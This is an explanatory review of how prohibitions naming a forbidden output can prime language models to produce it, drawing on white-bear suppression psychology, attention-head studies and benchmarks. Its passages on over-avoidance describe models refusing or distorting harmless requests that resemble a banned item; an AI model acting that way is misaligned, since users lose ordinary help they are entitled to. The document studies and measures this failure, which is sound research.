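# When Forbidden Examples Backfire: Priming and Over-Avoidance in Language Models

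## Forbidden examples and the two ways they misfire

A forbidden example is an output that someone names or shows to a language model and tells it not to produce. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and continue it. People often use forbidden examples when they write instructions for these programs. A company may list phrases its support bot must avoid, and a teacher may paste in a poor answer and ask for something unlike it.

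Suppose a user who is tired of "at the end of the day" as filler for "ultimately" tells a writing assistant not to use the phrase. The assistant may use it anyway, opening a draft with "At the end of the day, customers want their parcels on time." Or it may avoid harmless wording that resembles the phrase. When the user asks for the firm's payment terms, it might write that invoices are due "on the 30th or 31st (28th or 29th in February)" because "at the end of the month" is too close to the banned wording. Over-avoidance means avoiding or refusing harmless cases because they resemble a forbidden example. The form researchers measure most often is false refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request.

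A prohibition, meaning any instruction not to produce something, need not contain a forbidden example. "Avoid clichés" covers the phrase without naming it.

Users often complain that language models produce output they were told to avoid. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes* reports that ChatGPT used to keep writing em dashes for users who had told it not to. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the chatbot would now follow that instruction. Some users replied that theirs still produced the dashes, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. These complaints show that the failure happens, but not how often or whether naming the dash made it more likely.

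### From an instruction to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris".

A word may have several spellings and several tokens, so calculating its probability takes some care. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) multiplies the probabilities of each spelling's tokens by the probability that the word ends there, then adds the results for all the spellings (capitalised or not, with or without a leading space). Including the probability that the word ends keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". A cruder method is to sample many answers from the model and count those that contain the word.

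A model's context, or prompt, is all the text it reads before it answers: the developer's hidden instructions, the user's request and any earlier conversation. A prohibition is part of this text. It shifts the probabilities of the tokens the model might produce next, but does not guarantee that the model will avoid a forbidden word. A developer who wants a guarantee can block tokens outright. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Say It!* with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using any word on a forbidden list. Their program set the probability of the forbidden words' tokens to zero at every step. Such a block can also remove harmless words that share a stem with a forbidden one.

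A model may repeat a phrase it has just read in an instruction partly because ordinary text repeats itself. A page that mentions an unusual surname once will probably mention it again, so a model trained on such pages learns to raise the probability of whatever has already appeared. It does this using attention heads, which fetch information from earlier in the context and can fetch a phrase even when "do not" comes before it. Other heads counteract this tendency. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) switched off heads one at a time after an instruction not to mention a word. They found that 26.7% of heads had been raising the word's probability and 29.7% had been lowering it, while the rest made little difference.

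A model can learn from examples in its prompt or through fine-tuning. If a prompt contains three product updates in a dry tone, the fourth will probably be dry too, but the model itself has not changed, so the effect ends when the examples are removed. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, so the effect remains without the examples. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical trade-off. An instruction in a prompt is easy to write, but the developer must send it with every query, whereas fine-tuning happens once and can change behaviour in places where nobody wanted a change.

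OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had rewarded answers containing creature words. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet over training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Forbidden examples in prompts are often there to suppress a habit the model learned in training.

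### The four conditions

If a user bans "at the end of the day" and the writing assistant still produces it, the user cannot tell whether the ban prompted the phrase or it would have appeared anyway. A controlled experiment gives the model the same task under four conditions and changes only the sentence after the task. In the example below, the task is "Write a product update for our customers", and the invented percentages show the share of drafts that contain the phrase.

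| Condition | Sentence after the task | Drafts with the phrase (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | none | 2% |
| Neutral mention | "The phrase 'at the end of the day' has six words." | 10% |
| Prohibition that names the output | "Do not use the phrase 'at the end of the day'." | 4% |
| Prohibition that does not name it | "Do not use clichés." | 1% |

The comparison yields three quantities:

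- **Mention effect** = neutral mention − no mention = 10 − 2 = +8 points. This is the change that comes from the phrase appearing in the prompt, with nothing forbidden. A rise of this sort is priming.
- **Negation effect** = named prohibition − neutral mention = 4 − 10 = −6 points. This is the further change that comes from forbidding what the prompt has mentioned.
- **Net effect** = named prohibition − no mention = 4 − 2 = +2 points. It equals the mention effect plus the negation effect.

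So in the invented case, the negation removes most of the increase caused by the mention, but the user still gets twice as many unwanted phrases as they would have with no mention. Someone who looked only at the net effect might wrongly conclude that the model cannot understand "not".

The same +2 could also arise in other ways. If the neutral mention had given 4%, the mention effect would be +2 and the negation effect zero, as one would expect from a model that ignored the prohibition. If the neutral mention had given 2%, the whole rise would come from the prohibition. This last pattern most closely parallels ironic process theory, a psychological account of why people who try to suppress a thought find it coming back. The remedies also differ. The user should stop naming the phrase if the mention causes the rise, but firmer wording might be enough if the negation has no effect.

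The prohibition that does not name the phrase shows whether the user would have done better to leave the phrase out of the prompt. In the table, it does 3 points better than the prohibition that names the phrase. This may not hold in general, since "do not use clichés" helps only if the model counts the phrase as a cliché.

Experiments with all four conditions are hard to find. The closest is Ramnauth and Scassellati's (2026) *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, which tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on tasks such as describing an arctic environment. With no further instruction, the model named the target concept (here a white bear) in 10.0% of outputs. When the prompt asked the model to include the concept, that rose to 48.3%. The model never named it when told "Do not mention white bear" or when banned from mentioning or alluding to a large white arctic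 mammal. When the ban covered something unrelated, such as flowers, the model named the target in 12.3% of outputs.

Taken at face value, naming and forbidding the bear produces a net fall of 10 points, but two features of the design complicate this reading. First, the mention was a request, so the jump to 48.3% mostly reflects the model following an instruction, and the experiment doesn't measure a mention effect as defined above. Second, Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke a prohibition from their analysis of the prohibitions, because they wanted to study what happens inside the model when it complies. The number of outputs drops from 408 to 375 under the named ban and to 380 under the descriptive one. If every missing output was a violation, the true rates were about 8% and 7%, still below 10% but far from the near-total success that a zero suggests.

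Other studies measure only the net effect. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and compared the forbidden word's probability with no mention of it and with a prohibition that named it. The prohibition raised the probability in 27.2% of the cases where the model's top answer broke the rule and in 12.8% of those where it did not, or roughly one question in six overall. These figures include rises of any size, and some of the smallest are probably numerical noise. But this measure can also miss priming, because a mention that adds 8 points and a negation that removes 10 would register as a plain success.

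Mann and colleagues also never mention the word neutrally, since their "neutral" prompts omit the whole instruction, apparently including the word. They use "rebound" for another comparison, between the word's probability soon after the prohibition and its probability after the same prohibition followed by a very long stretch of distracting text.

The net effect of naming and banning words can also be a large drop in their use. Candussio and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on 194 Italian Taboo cards. The share of its descriptions that followed the rules rose from 34.0% when the prompt left out the forbidden words to 91.2% when the prompt listed and banned them. Taboo cards forbid words that people would naturally use in a description, so there was a lot of room for improvement. When an output is already rare, as in the invented example, a prohibition can't reduce it much, but mentioning it can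 make it much more common.

### Testing the harmless cases

None of these figures can detect over-avoidance. An assistant that answered every request with "I can't help with that" would score 0% under both prohibitions. To detect over-avoidance, a tester also needs harmless tasks that resemble the forbidden example. For the writing assistant, these could be payment terms, a note on closing times or a sentence about the last hours of a working day. The model answers each task once with the prohibition in its prompt and once without, and the tester checks whether the prohibition made the answers worse or made them disappear. The set should also include unrelated tasks, because the prohibition might make the model worse at all tasks, not just those that resemble the example.

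Stephan and colleagues ran a test like this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some contexts, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Not all were prohibitions. One asked for code without explanation in reply to specific Python coding questions. A question about implementing an algorithm in Python was in scope, and one about the Haitian revolution was well outside it. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing resembled the in-scope questions but was also outside.

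The prompt included the feedback and told the model to apply it selectively. The model scored 0.677 for following the feedback where it applied, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over its usual behaviour and 1 means a strong improvement. Its behaviour elsewhere, which ideally would not change, still shifted by 0.503. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback was relevant cut this unwanted shift to 0.246, but the score for following the feedback where it applied fell to 0.402.

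Later work on chatbots with stored user preferences found a similar link between the two. In *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, the models that most reliably applied preferences where they belonged also most often applied them where they did not. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) had Ministral-3-8B label each stored preference as one to apply or one to leave out. When the model also had to write an answer, its accuracy rose from 87% to 100% on the preferences it should apply but fell from 84% to 19% on those it should leave out. A test with only the first kind of preference would have shown an improvement. Preferences are a broader class than prohibitions, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common over-avoidance is, but the argument for two separate scores applies to prohibitions too.

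The evidence on actual prohibitions is weaker. Candussio and colleagues found that a judge model guessed Gemma's target word more often when the program blocked forbidden words during generation than when a prompt banned them (17.0% against 11.3%, a difference of about 11 cards out of 194). They suggest that a model told to avoid certain words writes "overly cautious" descriptions. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the gap is small.

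The goblin instruction raises the same question in a working product. OpenAI searched its training data and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Yet the line in Codex's prompt forbids mentioning any animal or creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported the line, and the developer Willison (2026) reproduced it on his weblog. A programmer who asks for character names for a pond game could reasonably expect a frog. OpenAI published no figures on whether the exception allows such uses, or on how much the line reduced mentions of goblins.

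### Four views

Four views of forbidden examples recur in the research, and more than one could be right. The first is that naming an output makes it more likely, because models tend to reuse what is in their context. The second is that most violations come from semantic pressure, which a prohibition may be too weak to overcome. Rana uses this term for the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nothing forbade it. The third, more favourable view is that bad examples can teach a model what to avoid, as long as good examples are included for contrast. The fourth is that prohibitions lead models to refuse harmless requests too, either because the model distinguishes these poorly from harmful ones (low discriminability) or because it has become readier to refuse any request (response bias).

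## Backfiring prohibitions in human psychology

*Don't Think of the White Bear* and *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* take their titles from a 1987 psychology experiment in which people tried not to think of a white bear. The experiment's finding was narrower than the claim people often cite it to prove, that forbidding a thought brings the thought on. Later research has cast doubt on part of the finding. Prohibitions can also backfire for reasons that have little to do with controlling thoughts. People may resent a rule, or learn from it how many others break it.

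### The white bear experiments

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) had 34 students sit alone with a tape recorder and say whatever came to mind. After some practice, half of the students spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear. They rang a bell each time they said "white bear" or thought of one. They then spent five minutes trying to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell. The other half did the two tasks in reverse order.

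A second experiment, with usable recordings from 49 students, repeated this and added a group who also suppressed first but were told to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind. The researchers counted bell rings and spoken mentions, treating a ring and a mention at the same moment as one.

| Group | White bear thoughts while suppressing (5 min) | White bear thoughts while trying to think of it (5 min) |
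|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, suppressed first | 6.30 | 22.06 |
| Experiment 1, suppressed second | 7.27 | 16.38 |
| Experiment 2, suppressed first | 9.17 | 34.05 |
| Experiment 2, suppressed second | 4.13 | 15.47 |
| Experiment 2, suppressed first with the Volkswagen | 5.94 | 21.00 |

Psychologists distinguish two ways suppression might backfire. Immediate enhancement means the thought occurs more often while the person is still trying to suppress it, and rebound means it occurs more often after they stop trying. The 1987 experiments found rebound but not immediate enhancement. In the first experiment, students who had already suppressed the bear later thought of it 22.06 times, against 16.38 for those who had not. In the opening five minutes, the suppressors thought of the bear 6.30 times, which is more than once a minute but well under half as often as the students who were trying to think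 of it.

Neither experiment included a group that heard about the bear and was then free to think about anything. Someone who had heard nothing about white bears would presumably have hardly thought of one in five minutes, so 6.30 looks like a net increase. But the mention alone might have caused it, much as an arbitrary number can sway people's estimates without any prohibition. The bell is another complication, because it required students to watch for the thought they were trying to avoid.

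The rebound finding compares one group's second five minutes with another group's first, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the difference.

Wegner and colleagues explained the rebound by what they called negative cuing. A student who is avoiding white bears might think about the light switch instead. The student soon gets bored with the switch, tries to remember the task, and thinks of the bear again. The student then moves on to other objects, such as the desk or the tape recorder. Each object becomes slightly associated with the bear as something that is not a white bear, so when the ban ends, the objects in the room remind the student of it.

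If that is right, a single distractor should leave fewer reminders. The Volkswagen group showed a smaller rebound, with 21.00 thoughts against 34.05. The Volkswagen did not clearly help during suppression itself, when the difference between 5.94 and 9.17 was not statistically reliable. In the recordings, the bear nearly always returned when a student had finished a sentence or a thought and fallen silent, which may explain why suppression was hard to keep up.

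### Ironic process theory

Negative cuing mainly concerns what happens after suppression. Wegner later proposed a theory of why suppression sometimes fails while it is still going on, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). For a dieter trying not to think about food, it works like this:

1. The dieter decides not to think about food.
2. An operating process searches for other thoughts, such as holiday plans, to occupy the dieter's mind. This takes effort.
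3. A monitoring process searches for thoughts of food, to check whether the operating process needs to do more. It runs automatically and takes little effort. Normally it has less influence on what the dieter thinks about than the operating process does.
4. The dieter then has to do something demanding, such as remember a long number. This mental load takes capacity away from the operating process but barely affects the monitor. The dieter is still on the lookout for food and has little else to think about, so food comes to mind.

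The failure is ironic because the monitor exists to make suppression work. Without mental load, it does help, and Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, credits monitoring with helping people avoid the worst thing in most situations. The theory therefore predicts that an instruction such as "don't think of X" will usually work but can backfire under load.

Wegner, Erber and Zanakos tested a similar prediction about mood in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993). They asked people who were reminiscing about a happy or sad event to make their mood better or worse. People with nothing else to do succeeded, but those who had to rehearse a nine-digit number at the same time reported that their mood had changed in the opposite direction.

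### What the combined evidence shows

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined the results of 31 studies. It expressed each result as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A positive *d* means that people who suppressed a thought had it more, or had it more readily available, than people who had concentrated on it.

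| Comparison | Number of results | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | +0.34 | +0.07 to +0.61 |
| After suppression (rebound) | 41 | +0.19 | +0.02 to +0.35 |

The first two rows match the theory well. Without load, suppressors had far fewer of the unwanted thoughts, and with load they had somewhat more. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier meta-analyses found no immediate enhancement because they did not look separately at studies with load.

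However, Wang and colleagues included only studies in which the comparison group tried to think of the target, and excluded those in which it could think freely. That suits a test of ironic process theory, which predicts that load will undermine concentration as well as suppression. But it means that part of the +0.34 may come from people under load failing to concentrate on the target. Likewise, the −1.38 shows only that people who try to avoid a thought have less of it than people who try to have it, not that suppressing a thought works better than leaving it alone.

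The evidence on load is also limited, with seven results from 355 people. Most of the studies did not randomly assign people to suppress with or without load, so comparing the first two rows mostly means comparing different studies. Those studies also measured thoughts differently. With load, researchers mostly used indirect measures such as reaction times, which can show that a thought comes to mind easily even if the person never reports having it. The one study with load that relied on people's own reports found no enhancement. Wegner and Erber did vary load in an experiment published in 1992, and suppressors did better than concentrators without load but worse with it.

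The rebound is less well established than its fame suggests. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, a 2001 meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street that shares its title with the white bear paper, found a small to moderate rebound whose size depended on the thought and on how researchers measured it. Wang and colleagues found a small effect that was no longer distinguishable from zero after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They warn that this correction can be unreliable when results vary as much as these do, and they call for large preregistered studies. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, describes the field's results as highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by the artificial conditions of the experiments.

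Memory research tests suppression differently. In a think/no-think experiment, people learn pairs of words, such as "roach" and "ordeal". The experimenter then shows them "roach" alone and asks them either to recall the other word or to keep it out of mind. Finally, they try to recall all the pairs, including some they neither practised nor suppressed. If they remember the suppressed words less well than these untouched ones, suppression has weakened the memory, which is the opposite of a rebound.

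People in these experiments typically remember suppressed words less well than words they practised, but the practice could explain that. Researchers still debate whether suppression itself causes forgetting, according to *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020), a meta-analysis of 25 studies. People forget less when they have to do a difficult counting task while suppressing, which fits Wegner's account of effort. The design also differs from the white bear task in a way that matters for forbidden examples. People see "roach" but not "ordeal" while suppressing, so the instruction does not name what they must keep out of mind.

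### When people resist the rule

Reactance is resistance to a threatened freedom. According to the theory J. W. Brehm set out in 1966, restricting what a person may do makes the forbidden option more attractive and motivates the person to regain it. A teenager who had no interest in a party may want to go once a parent forbids it.

In reactance, the teenager comes to want the forbidden thing, whereas someone caught in an ironic process still wants to avoid it. Reactance should be strongest when an order feels controlling, and should not arise when people choose to suppress a thought. An ironic effect can occur even when they choose to, and it depends on cognitive load. Laboratory studies have trouble separating the two because the experimenter nearly always gives the order to suppress. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reactance may have inflated the immediate enhancement they found.

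Wegner and colleagues considered and rejected reactance as an explanation for the rebound. They argued that an order to think of a white bear restricts freedom just as much as an order not to. If reactance caused the rebound, students who first had to think of the bear should have been especially good at avoiding it afterwards, by about as much as the other group rebounded. In the first experiment, they were no better at avoiding it, thinking of the bear 7.27 times while suppressing, against 6.30 for those who suppressed first.

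The second experiment weakens this argument. The students who first had to think of the bear did suppress it better than those who suppressed first, with 4.13 thoughts against 9.17. That is a factor of 2.2, the same as for the rebound in that experiment (34.05 against 15.47). Reactance predicts this pattern. Wegner and colleagues wrote that they could not tell why the difference in suppression had appeared, and did not connect it with reactance, though they considered that the group that suppressed first might simply have been readier to report thoughts.

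They also measured how long students talked about the bear, and on that measure the difference during suppression disappeared (7.71 seconds for those who suppressed first, 9.07 for those who suppressed second). This counts against both explanations. But the rebound in talking time, 115.53 seconds compared with 64.87, fell just short of statistical significance. It is unclear from the two experiments whether reactance contributed.

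### When a sign reveals what others do

A notice against an act can also reveal that many people commit it. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, studied this at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were pocketing fossilised wood. The park's signs warned that it was losing 14 tons of wood a year to theft. The researchers distinguish between descriptive norms (what people commonly do) and injunctive norms (what people approve of). They worried that the signs made theft look normal.

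Over five weekends, researchers put up one of four signs at the start of a path and laid out 20 marked pieces of wood along it. Two hours later, they counted how many pieces were missing.

| Wording of the sign | Pieces taken |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 19 of 240 (7.92%) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 (5.00%) |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 (5.33%) |
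| Please don't remove the wood from the park | 5 of 300 (1.67%) |

Visitors stole the most wood when the sign mentioned past thefts and the least when it plainly prohibited stealing. The prohibition named the forbidden act and showed it, with a picture of a visitor stealing wood and a red circle and bar over the hand. It still worked better than the sign that asked visitors to leave the wood and showed one of them photographing it. Cialdini and colleagues think the negative wording drew more attention to the message. Since the pictures changed along with the words, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

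These percentages are based on 55 stolen pieces. The difference between the sign about past thefts and the one about past good behaviour (7.92% against 5.00%) could easily be due to chance, though the theft rate was significantly higher with the sign about past thefts than with the other three signs combined. The statistical tests also treat each piece as a separate decision, though one visitor might have taken several.

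More importantly, the study had no condition without a sign, so it cannot show that any sign increased theft. Business Recycling's *Positive Social Proof* gives a theft rate of 2.92% without a sign, which would mean that the sign about past thefts nearly tripled theft, but this figure does not appear in the 2006 paper.

Winter studied a similar problem, hikers leaving the trails in California's Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks, and included a comparison with no sign. Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs* reports that 30.9% of hikers strayed without a sign, 18.7% with a sign saying that many past visitors had left the paths, and 5% with a sign asking people not to leave them. The sign about other people's behaviour reduced straying less than the direct request did, but it did not backfire.

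### What a parallel in a language model would require

A language model would show an ironic effect in Wegner's sense only if the negation effect were positive, meaning that the prohibition made the output more likely than a neutral mention does. The increase would also have to depend on load.

Suppose "at the end of the day" appears in 10% of drafts after a neutral mention and in 4% after a prohibition that names it. When the model has to do a demanding second task at the same time, the rate after the prohibition rises to 15%. If the rate after the neutral mention stays at 10%, the prohibition is now making the phrase more common, as ironic process theory would predict. If the neutral rate rises to 18%, the prohibition still reduces use of the phrase, but the second task has made it more common in both conditions. Someone who tested only the prohibition couldn't distinguish these cases,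 because the rate would rise from 4% to 15% in both.

It is less clear what should count as load for a model. The long distracting text that Mann and colleagues used is a reasonable candidate, but it could also weaken the instruction's effect on the output. If "do not" no longer had an effect but the phrase still did, the model should use the phrase about as often as it would after a neutral mention under the same load, so only a higher rate would suggest an ironic effect.

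## The view that naming an output makes it more likely

A user who bans a word by name has to put it in the prompt, where it might otherwise never have appeared. On the first view, its presence there can be enough to make the model use it anyway.

Suppose someone asks for a text about farm animals and adds "do not mention sheep". Mann and colleagues, like Ramnauth and Scassellati, start from the premise that a model has to represent sheep internally to obey, because it needs some record of what to avoid when it chooses its next word. But models also tend to repeat recent words, including "sheep", whether the word appeared in a request, a passing remark or a ban. The ban therefore has to counteract the increase in likelihood that it caused by naming the word. If the ban's effect weakens, perhaps because a lot of other text has come in between, the model may mention sheep anyway.

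There is good evidence that naming an output makes it more likely when the prompt forbids nothing. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this effect contextual entrainment. Models give a higher probability to tokens that have appeared in the context, even irrelevant ones. Reading "Bananas are yellow" before completing "Greece is located in" raises the score a model gives "yellow". A single random word, such as "Promotion", also becomes more likely after the model reads it, though it has no factual or grammatical connection to Greece. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same effect for whole sentences. After reading "Paris is part of France", a model becomes more likely to give that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in, and less likely to give the correct answer.

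These are mention effects, as defined earlier. They show that naming a word can raise its probability, but they do not show what happens when the prompt also forbids that word.

### Heads that copy and heads that suppress copies

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as completing patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose a prompt contains "Professor Abernathy" and, some lines later, "Professor" again. An attention head in an early layer has marked each token with information about the token before it, so "Abernathy" is marked as following "Professor". At the second "Professor", the induction head attends to "Abernathy" because of that mark and raises the probability that it comes next. This works even on sequences of random tokens.

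Researchers worked out the mechanism in tiny two-layer models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the mechanism is more complex in larger models but follows the same principle. Banned words and phrases often consist of several tokens, and models can copy these too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies some heads in Llama-2-7B that copy one token at a time and others that copy whole multi-token words.

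Induction in this strict sense can't fully explain why a model uses a word it was told to avoid. In "do not mention sheep", "sheep" follows "mention", so an induction head should mainly make "sheep" more likely after another "mention". There is no obvious reason it would do so after "the farmer keeps". Contextual entrainment is broader because it makes a word more likely without a repeated cue.

Other heads push the other way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these in GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019. When the text so far is "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

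1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves "war" more likely.

For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attended to the token, that token was among the ten it pushed down most. McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary web text.

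Mann and colleagues describe this head as lowering the probability of tokens the model treats as forbidden, but the original finding is more general. The head acts on any word that has appeared before and that the model is about to repeat, whether or not anyone has banned it. It should act on "sheep" the same way after "sheep have four legs" as after a ban on the word. Copy suppression may help a model obey a ban, but nothing in this research suggests that the head responds to the ban itself.

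It does show a gap in the argument that representing a word leads to producing it. The head can make "love" less likely only because "love" is in the context. So a record of the forbidden word could help the model avoid the word as well as lead it to copy the word.

### What remains inside the model during a ban

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested the first half of the argument, that a model still represents the forbidden concept while obeying the instruction to avoid it. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a concept is present. A score near 1 means the probe detects the concept. They also measured how close the model's finished answers were in meaning to the concept. The table gives averages over 17 concepts, such as white bears, knives and self-harm.

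| Instruction after the task | Probe score, layer 1 | Similarity of answer to concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 0.275 |
| Request to include the concept | 0.761 | 0.395 |
| Ban that names the concept | 0.792 | 0.284 |
| Ban that describes the concept without naming it | 0.664 | 0.282 |
| Ban on an unrelated concept | not given | 0.299 |

The probe detected the concept about as strongly under the ban as under the request, as expected, because both prompts name the concept and this probe score averages over the whole text. The score under the descriptive ban is more informative, because the model still represents something close to the concept even though that prompt never names it. Leaving out the name may therefore prevent copying without preventing representation. If representation alone were enough to cause priming, prohibitions that avoid the name would also backfire.

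Ironic process theory would also predict a stronger representation under a ban than under a mention, which Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find. The ban's small lead in the table comes from the layer where the ban differed most from no instruction. With a probe that read only the concept's own tokens, the request scored slightly higher than the ban in most of the deeper layers they report (for instance, 0.903 against 0.830 at layer 12).

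One of their results does look ironic. When the probe read only the last token, it scored 0.667 under the ban at layer 3, compared with 0.366 under the request and 0.389 with no instruction. But the wording of the prompts could explain the difference. In their samples, the ban ends with "white bear", so its last token comes straight after the concept, while the request ends with "in the description". Some attention heads also attended to the concept more under the ban than under the request, although average attention to it was slightly lower.

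Ramnauth and Scassellati argue that the forbidden concept leaks into the answers too. A model told not to mention self-harm, for example, often writes about crisis management and safety planning. In the table, answers under the named ban are slightly closer to the concept than answers with no instruction, by 0.012 on matched prompts. However, bans on an unrelated concept move the answers twice as far towards the original one, by 0.024 on average. The leak may therefore have little to do with which concept the prompt forbids. If a prompt about the Arctic rules out flowers, the model might simply write more about animals instead.

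### The White Bear study

Mann and colleagues measured the forbidden word's probability directly. They built ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts made from templates. Each prompt gives a topic, forbids one word and then adds between 0 and 1,024 tokens of distracting text. The distractors come in three kinds:

- Semantic distractors are coherent text on the topic that leaves out the forbidden word. After a request to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep, one example says that farmers often raise cows and pigs for food.
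- Syntactic distractors are grammatical filler with little meaning.
- Repetition restates the surrounding content, again without the forbidden word.

The researchers ran the prompts through nine open models and recorded the probability that the forbidden word would come next. They did not have the models write answers. They express the result in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

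rebound = log₂(probability after this distractor) − average log₂(probability after the longest distractors)

The longest distractors are the top 5% by length for each model. A positive result means the word was more likely than after one of these distractors, and Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound.

The next table gives the average rebound over the whole range of lengths, counting any fall below the baseline as zero.

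| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Average | 2.65 | 2.17 | 1.45 |

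Mann and colleagues conclude that semantic distractors cause the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. The averages support this ranking, but only four of the nine models show it. In Bloom, repetition produced the largest rebound of the three. Mann and colleagues also say that repetition supports suppression, but in eight models the word was still more likely than at baseline at some lengths.

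GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, showed almost no rebound. GPT-NeoX-20B is about as large and had one of the strongest rebounds, so size does not explain the difference. Mann and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's use of synthetic training data or differences in the model's design might be responsible, but they did not test either idea.

They also claim that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. They report where in the range of distractor lengths the rebound had fallen to half its peak. This happened within the shortest 23% of distractors in every case except GPT-OSS with repetition, which had no positive rebound to halve. Because the lengths double at each step, that probably means within a few dozen tokens. The banned word was most probable soon after the ban and became less probable as more text followed.

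A second experiment tested whether models give different probabilities to neutral and negative statements about the same concept. Models with a larger difference tended to have a longer-lasting rebound, with a correlation of about 0.44. Mann and colleagues suggest that models with richer representations may be less able to suppress a concept. With only nine models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

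### The heads behind the rebound

In the test mentioned earlier, Mann and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. The model has more than 1,000 heads, but 15 to 20 of them typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The largest effects reached about 4 points on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, enough to multiply or divide a word's odds by about 55.

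Attention heads in the first eight layers tended to lower the forbidden word's probability. The heads that lowered it most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were around layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues interpret this as the model starting to follow the instruction, then partly undoing that effect.

A simpler reading is that the amplifiers are ordinary copying heads and the suppressors include ordinary copy-suppression heads. To rule this out, the researchers would need to switch off the same heads after a neutral mention of the word. If the effects were the same, the heads would not be specific to prohibitions.

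Switching off one head at a time can also mislead, because other heads may compensate. McDougall and colleagues found that when they removed heads that copy a name in GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression heads had less to copy-suppress and so suppressed less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation in that task. If Llama behaves similarly, the test may understate how much the amplifying heads matter.

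In a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rana found that the forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from attention.

### What the baseline leaves out

The main weakness of the White Bear study is its baseline. Mann and colleagues treat the word's probability after the longest distractors as its natural level, assuming the ban's effect has worn off by then. But those distractors also separate the word from everything else in the prompt, so the effects of the other text may have worn off too.

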